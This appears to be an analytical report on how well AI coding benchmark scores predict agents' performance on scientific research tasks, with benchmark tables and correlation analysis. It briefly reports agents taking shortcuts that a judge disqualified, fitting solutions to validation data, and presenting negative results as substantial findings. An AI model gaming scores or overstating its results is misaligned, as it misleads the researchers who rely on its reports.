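Here $m$ is the agent's score and $m^*$ is the published one, and the sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. An agent matches the paper if $g$ is at least 0 and clearly surpasses it if $g$ is above 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve agents, matching 47.8% of the papers and clearly surpassing 17.8%. GPT-5.5 matched three fewer papers (44.4%), even though the benchmark's judge disqualified 13 of its submissions for taking shortcuts.

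Wang, Cheng and colleagues classified 900 runs by ten of the agents. Engineering accounted for 82.7% of the successes. The most common approach, used in 45.5% of all successes, was to treat the scientific problem as ordinary prediction and train a model on examples with known answers. The rest of the successes came from an alternative the agent reasoned out from the science (8.3%) or a method in line with the paper's own (9.0%).

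Choosing the wrong method caused 45.1% of the failures, compared with 24.4% for too little time or computation and 3.1% for misunderstanding the task. Choosing a method well may require knowledge of the field, so the failures give less support to the view that engineering skill is enough.

But being told the method doesn't help much if the agent can't build it in time. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the original paper and had to reproduce its method. It got within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the paper, it had matched or beaten the published score on 33. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent that must follow the paper can't switch to an easier method. Still, agents on ASI-Bench also gained little from being told which method to use.

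### Fields that every agent finds hard

The agents tend to succeed and fail in the same fields. The table shows how often they matched the published result, with the median for the ten agents whose runs Wang, Cheng and colleagues analysed.

| Domain | Tasks | Median of ten agents | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 56.2% | 50.0% |
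| Cellular omics (molecular data from cells) | 31 | 35.5% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |

Each agent's ranking of the six domains correlates with the ranking by these medians at 0.71 or higher, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some agreement is automatic because every agent contributes to the medians. The 60.0% rate is only three tasks out of five, and no agent clearly surpassed the published result on any of the five.

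A shared order suggests that the agents have weaknesses in common. On SpatialBench, for example, four models from two companies made the same statistical mistake when comparing the sexes. On NatureBench, though, the order may partly reflect how good the published methods are in each field.

If every current model lacks some scientific skill, two models with equal coding scores will both do badly on tasks that need it, and comparing them won't reveal the weakness. Coding scores can therefore fail to reflect an important scientific skill even when the two models also score the same on scientific tasks.

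The models may still have different strengths despite the shared order. Opus 4.7 matched five of the eleven papers in molecular design and GPT-5.5 matched two, while GPT-5.5 matched five of the fourteen in biomedical modelling and Opus 4.7 matched three. These differences are too small to show that each model has its own speciality.

### When a score can guide the work

AGENT4SCI and NatureBench both select tasks whose results a program can score. About 200 of 2,500 research articles passed NatureBench's first filter, which required a machine-learning task, automatic scoring and public data. AGENT4SCI took 10 benchmarks from the 207 scientific papers in one conference track. The tasks are therefore far from a random sample of research. However, these figures don't measure what share of science suits agents, because practical limits such as training time also excluded many papers.

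*FrontierCS* contains 240 computer science problems for which nobody knows the best solution, but a program can score any proposed solution. An agent can therefore work on them much as it would repair code using a failing test, by trying a change, keeping it if the score rises, and trying another.

This works only as long as the score tracks the real goal. Zhong and colleagues gave two agents three days to improve the forest carbon forecasts. GPT-5.4 spent much of the time blending predictions from 80 to 100 trained models. It cut the error by 37% on its validation data, the examples it used to choose between solutions, but its error on the held-out test data was 25% higher than the published model's. The agent had fitted its solution to the validation data. Part of the contrast may also come from the models being compared, since Zhong and colleagues list the first figure as the result of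 an ensemble and the second as the result of a single model.

PFDelta has a different weakness, because its original score ignores running time. A standard numerical solver can find the exact answer for PFDelta's small grids, so an agent could score almost perfectly by calling one. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents general instructions to review the literature, use all their hardware and question their own plans every hour. With these instructions, Opus's mean gain across the benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and its gain on PFDelta from 64.4% to 91.0%. On PFDelta, the agent used the model's prediction as a starting point and refined the voltages with the power-flow equations. This was a sensible use of physics, but the lack of a time limit may have made it look better than it was.

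Even within engineering, coding agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how these agents contribute to the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. From March to October, the share of tasks on which agents needed no human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

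These are a company's estimates about its own work, but they suggest that agents are not simply good at engineering and bad at research. Agents usually fail at writing inference code, which is engineering. A coding score averages over many such skills, so a model can score high and still be poor at the kind of engineering a scientific project needs.

### Correct numbers in a weak paper

Agents do worse when they also have to decide what would make a result convincing. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on a project the physicist had worked on. The agent receives a short brief like one from the head of a research group. It has up to ten hours to plan and carry out the research, and must submit numerical results and a paper.

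A program checks the numbers. A grading agent then applies criteria written by the physicist, some of which are essential to the scientific validity of the work. An attempt passes only if its numbers are right and it meets all the essential criteria. The table shows results for seven of the 22 models, each with three attempts per task at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Numbers correct | Full pass |
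|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |

Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 of its 168 attempts, but 31 of those 77 failed an essential criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right about equally often, but GPT-6.1 Sol passed more than twice as many attempts as Gemini 4 Argon. This difference in passes is about 1.7 standard errors when tasks are treated as the units of analysis. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, may also favour models from its own family. When You and colleagues tried Opus 5.5 as the grader, it was more lenient towards Claude models.

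GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have similar coding scores but differ here too. Astra leads by 13.7 points on full passes (2.0 standard errors) and by 19.1 points on correct numbers (2.3 standard errors), a measure that involves no grading agent. The two models tied on ScienceIDE-Hard, whose tasks take the form of software repair. Together, these results fit the idea that engineering skill carries over to scientific software but is not enough for open-ended research.

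Other explanations are possible. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold. Physicists also read all of Astra's attempts in one set of runs and repaired the faulty tasks they found. Faults that affect only other models are therefore more likely to remain, which could favour Astra over Opus 5.

The physicists who reviewed Astra's failed attempts found insufficient rigour in 48% of them, poor physical intuition in 34% and weak use of the literature in 27%, and an attempt could have several faults. In one typical error, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check could not expose the mistake. Gaps in physics knowledge were less common. Some of the failures of rigour were also software bugs, in which the agent's code didn't handle edge cases.

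### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no numerical target. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate funds for computing. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

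The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers, then tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated themselves, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

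The agents got plenty of feedback but mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and were given many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. On a benchmark such as AGENT4SCI, an agent can test within minutes or hours whether a change helps, but when a reviewer says the evidence is weak, the agent has to work out which new experiment would be stronger and whether to start again.

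The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the scaffold is a less likely cause. Both models are now some way behind the best. On FrontierPhysics, GPT-6 Astra passes about three times as many attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a newer model might get further with the same two questions.

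## How well coding scores predict scientific performance

Judging whether coding scores are a poor proxy for scientific performance requires results from many models rather than a few pairs with similar coding scores. Across large collections of models, those that do well on one kind of test usually do well on the others.

### Correlations across many models

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared every pair of 15 benchmarks. For each pair, it ranked the models that had results on both and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. One passage in its write-up swaps these last two figures,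 but the group's summary, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, matches the figures given here.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found similar agreement in more uniform data from Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same scaffold. Across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting), the average rank correlation was 0.79, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

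These figures are only indirect evidence about research. Epoch AI had no separate category for science, and the scientific benchmarks in Zhu's data consist of exam questions, physics problems and short programs. The best available evidence on scientific agent tasks comes from a handful of models with scores on both coding and scientific agent benchmarks. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the scores discussed in earlier sections.

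| Coding benchmark | Scientific benchmark | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science, current leaderboard | 5 | 0.82 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierPhysics, full passes | 5 | 0.82 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ScienceIDE-Hard | 4 | 0.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | GeneBench-Pro | 4 | 0.86 |

All five correlations are high, which is evidence against coding scores being a poor proxy for scientific performance. But the correlations are very uncertain. With five models, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.99. A correlation can also depend heavily on one model. The correlation on ScienceIDE-Hard falls from 0.90 to −0.26 without GPT-5.6 Sol, which has by far the lowest coding score of the benchmark's four models.

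### Why close rivals can still differ

Dropping Sol has such a large effect because the other three models have nearly the same coding score. A correlation depends on the range of models in the sample as well as on the two tests. Epoch AI's data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. The correlation shrinks in a group of similar models, which statisticians call range restriction.

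Suppose we measure both scores in standard deviations from the average, and they have a correlation of $r$ across all models. A model with coding score $x$ then has an expected science score of $rx$. Actual science scores scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Now take a narrower group, and let $u$ be the spread of its coding scores divided by the spread across all models. The predictable part of the science scores shrinks to $ru$, but the scatter stays the same. The correlation within the group is therefore

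$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation $r$ between coding and science scores is 0.8 across all models, the correlation $r'$ within a group that has a fifth of the full spread in coding scores is about 0.26. Coding scores that predict science scores well across all models would therefore predict them only weakly among models with similar coding scores.

Two models with equal coding scores have the same expected science score, but their actual scores vary independently around it. The standard deviation of the gap between their science scores is $\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$, compared with $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, for two models picked at random.

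| Correlation across all models | Correlation in a group with a fifth of the spread | Typical science gap at equal coding scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

If coding and science scores have a correlation of 0.8, the typical science gap between two models with the same coding score is only 40% smaller than between two models chosen at random. Some such pairs will therefore probably differ widely in science, even if coding scores are a good proxy overall.

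The largest gap in the matched-pair table, 38 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, is unusual but not extraordinary. The scores of twelve systems on that leaderboard (the nine from the first release plus Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5) have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If their correlation with coding scores is 0.8, the typical gap between models with equal coding scores is about 19 points. A gap of 38 points or more would then occur in about one matched pair in twenty, and the chance of finding at least one is higher because the table contains several pairs. This estimate is rough because it assumes a correlation and treats the scores as normally distributed, although most of the twelve are bunched at the low end.

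The gap can still have a cause. The scatter includes the effects of everything that affects science scores without affecting coding scores equally, such as knowledge of a field, the fit between model and scaffold, and the screening of tasks against Opus 5. Any correlation below 1 leaves room for such factors. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would leave 36% of the variance in science scores unexplained by coding scores ($1 - r^2$). So it is true but not very informative to say that scientific tasks depend on something coding scores don't capture.

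The correlation between benchmarks can fall because the models being compared are closer in ability, an effect called range restriction. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared successive groups of models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. That may be right, but range restriction could explain the whole fall if the later models varied about a quarter as much as the earlier ones, and four models are too few to tell.

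A correlation around 0.8 also leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, from their answers to a small set of cheap test questions that don't need an agent. The predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation above 0.80, and the average error was under four points, yet the method put about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Its questions were chosen specifically to predict those benchmarks, an advantage that coding benchmarks don't have when they are used to predict scientific performance.

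### One general component and a weaker second one

One way to investigate why coding scores might predict scientific performance is principal component analysis, which summarises many scores in a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models. The second varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If there are only two benchmarks, coding and science, and their correlation is 0.8, the first component adds the two standardised scores together and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second subtracts one score from the other, which measures how much better a model is at one than at the other, and accounts for the remaining 10%.

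Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounts for about half the variance. It gives positive and fairly similar weights to very different tests, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Models that score high on one therefore tend to score high on the other.

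The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weights to benchmarks of agents doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may affect the components, and none of the ten models is recent.

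Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves a model at coding also improves it at science. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and need separate training, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

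Coding scores would keep predicting science scores in a deep world, but in a contingent world they would do so only as long as developers kept investing in both. In the contingent case, a company that put most of its effort into coding could raise its coding scores without improving its science scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

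Newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to make scores rise together, so a general component doesn't have to be an ability. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance of the dominant factor (a factor is similar to a component but covers only what the benchmarks have in common). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that model size plays the same role. Larger models score higher on most tests, so a factor that looks like general ability may largely measure size. According to Zhu, adjusting those scores for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

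### Training towards a coding benchmark

If the deep explanation were right, training a model to do better on one coding benchmark should help at least with other coding tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested this with seven published models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing software issues. All seven started from small open-weight Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the training raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points.

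Shibaev and colleagues based the first three new tests on Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model had to write a missing function from its description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. If training on issues had taught the models to work with repositories in general, they should have improved on the Django tasks, which come from a familiar codebase.

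Trained models did worse than they had before training in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in the other 10. Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks, and one of them fell from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing functions. Without those two, the trained models did worse in 11 comparisons and better in nine, so it is safer to conclude that the training brought no general improvement than that it did harm.

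Shibaev and colleagues trained models on one Django task at a time. Each model improved on the task it was trained on, but 13 of 18 scores on the other tests fell. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to complete functions gained 14.5 points on completion and lost 22.8 on repair.

Two of the seven models score similarly on one coding benchmark but very differently on another. DeepSWE-Preview (a model that shares its name with a benchmark) scores 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 60.1% on LiveCodeBench, while SWE-agent-LM-32B scores 40.2% and 25.2%. Their base models score 61.0% and 28.2% on LiveCodeBench, so training left that gap almost unchanged while bringing the two models to nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified.

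This evidence applies most directly to small models with narrow training. Leading developers train their models on many kinds of tasks at once, and those models improve on many benchmarks together. Shibaev and colleagues also gave each model one attempt per task and used no scaffold, so they would have missed any improvement in planning or tool use. The results make it plausible that a leading model's coding score could rise faster than its scientific ability, but they don't show that this has happened.

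### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, researchers tried to separate the abilities directly by extending Epoch AI's index to give every model four ability scores instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards success, and a difficulty that the weighted sum of a model's abilities has to overcome. A statistical program estimates the abilities, weights and difficulties together from published benchmark scores. The program isn't given any information about which ability a benchmark is supposed to test, so the researchers name each ability afterwards, based on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

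- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and advanced mathematics
- Agentic capabilities: long jobs, including SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects
- Fluid intelligence: abstract visual puzzles
- Legacy question answering: older tests that current models rarely take

SWE-bench Pro separates from scientific knowledge, which supports the view that coding scores leave out something that matters for science. The four-axis version also predicts held-out scores much better than a single-ability version.

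But the estimates rest on little data and strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker on average. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. To get a single set, the modellers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as non-experts on every axis, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

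The tests behind the scientific axis also reward breadth of recall, which is quite different from doing research. This is why every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on that axis, including committees of experts. A scientific agent task probably draws on both axes, since the agent needs to know the field and complete a long job. If so, a coding score would predict an agent's ability to complete long jobs much better than its knowledge of the field. Estimating how much each axis contributes would take scores from many models on benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench-Science.

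### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use two criteria to judge a test's construct validity. As Kearns explains, tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with other mathematics tests, there is little reason to think it measures mathematics in particular.

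Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category suggests that coding benchmarks mostly agree with one another, though the figure also includes pairs of mathematics and reasoning tests. Some models are exceptions. Among the ten models compared in *Before They Can Solve* (2026), Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth on the first and sixth on the second. Two models that are equal at one kind of coding may therefore differ at another.

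Discriminant validity is weaker. The median correlation across categories is 0.68, only 0.11 lower than within categories. Coding benchmarks apparently measure, in large part, whatever makes models good at tests in general. This is a flaw in a measure of coding, but it is why coding scores predict science scores, so a benchmark that measured only coding skill would be a worse proxy for research.

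Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores and then looked for separate abilities. In the three-factor solution, Terminal-Bench 2.1 loads almost entirely on the first factor, GPQA Diamond on the second, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, on the third. SciCode, in which models write programs for research problems, loads mainly on the same factor as GPQA Diamond, even though it is a programming test. This fits the idea that scientific content affects scores separately from programming skill. However, the rule Zhu set in advance for choosing the number of factors supports only one, so the three-way split is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

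A second test measured how well 11 of the benchmarks predict the one left out. For four benchmarks of practical work, including Terminal-Bench, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance in scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The factors also did better than the average with simple linear methods, but worse with more flexible methods that predicted less well. The scores seem to have some structure beyond general capability, but it adds little to the prediction.

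Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format, which may partly explain the correlation of 1.00 between Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science. To separate the effects of format and content, researchers would need the same models' results on software and scientific tasks in each of two formats, such as code repair and open-ended analysis. The repair tasks that Xu and colleagues collected from scientific software would cover one of these four combinations. If content matters more than format, scores on scientific repair should correlate more strongly with scores on scientific analysis than with scores on ordinary software repair.

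Developers of coding benchmarks have done little to establish what their scores measure. Berndt and colleagues examined eight benchmarks used in recent model reports and found that only two had an explicit statement of what they are meant to measure. Seven of the eight report a pass rate as their main result, which can't show whether the tasks measure one skill or several. Berndt and colleagues conclude that a score should count as evidence about the kind of task in the benchmark, rather than about software engineering as a whole. They plan to test how coding skills relate to one another.

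### What a coding score can decide

Whether a coding score is good enough depends on how far apart the models are. If coding and science scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a model's lead in coding gives the following chance that it also leads in science:

| Lead in coding, in standard deviations | Chance of also leading in science |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 83% |
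| 2 | 97% |

A laboratory can use coding scores to rule out models that are far behind, or to choose three or four to test on its own data. Between the best two, a small lead in coding predicts which is better at scientific tasks only slightly more often than chance. If the models came out at about the same time, a correct prediction is probably less likely than the table shows, because part of the overall correlation comes from models improving at both coding and science over the years. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models from the same release period. Shibaev and colleagues similarly conclude that, even for coding itself, benchmarks distinguish weak models from strong ones but are unreliable for comparing models with close scores.

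In safety assessments, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it. A company or government institute may need to know whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous biological work, and a modest coding score can't rule this out. Suppose a model's coding score predicts a science score half a standard deviation below the level at which a developer would add safeguards. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.8, the model still has about a one-in-five chance of being above that level. The risk is greater for models trained specifically for biology. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index despite being very capable in its own field.

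A high coding score is a reason for a safety assessor to test a model's scientific abilities thoroughly. It can't replace those tests, since the model may be worse at science than its coding score suggests.

Scientific tests can also understate a model's ability if its scaffold is weak. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code had the lowest score of all 13 model-scaffold pairs, but it scored 15 points higher in Codex, so testing it only in Claude Code would have seriously underrated it. A scaffold tailored to the domain can raise scores further, as LatchBio's did for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the scaffold that suits it best.

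A low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Assessors can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by running it in several scaffolds, including at least one built for the field, and then confirming the best result on new tasks, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. When a model does much worse on scientific tasks than its coding score predicts, assessors should check its trajectories for failed tool calls, early stops and refusals before concluding that it can't do the science.
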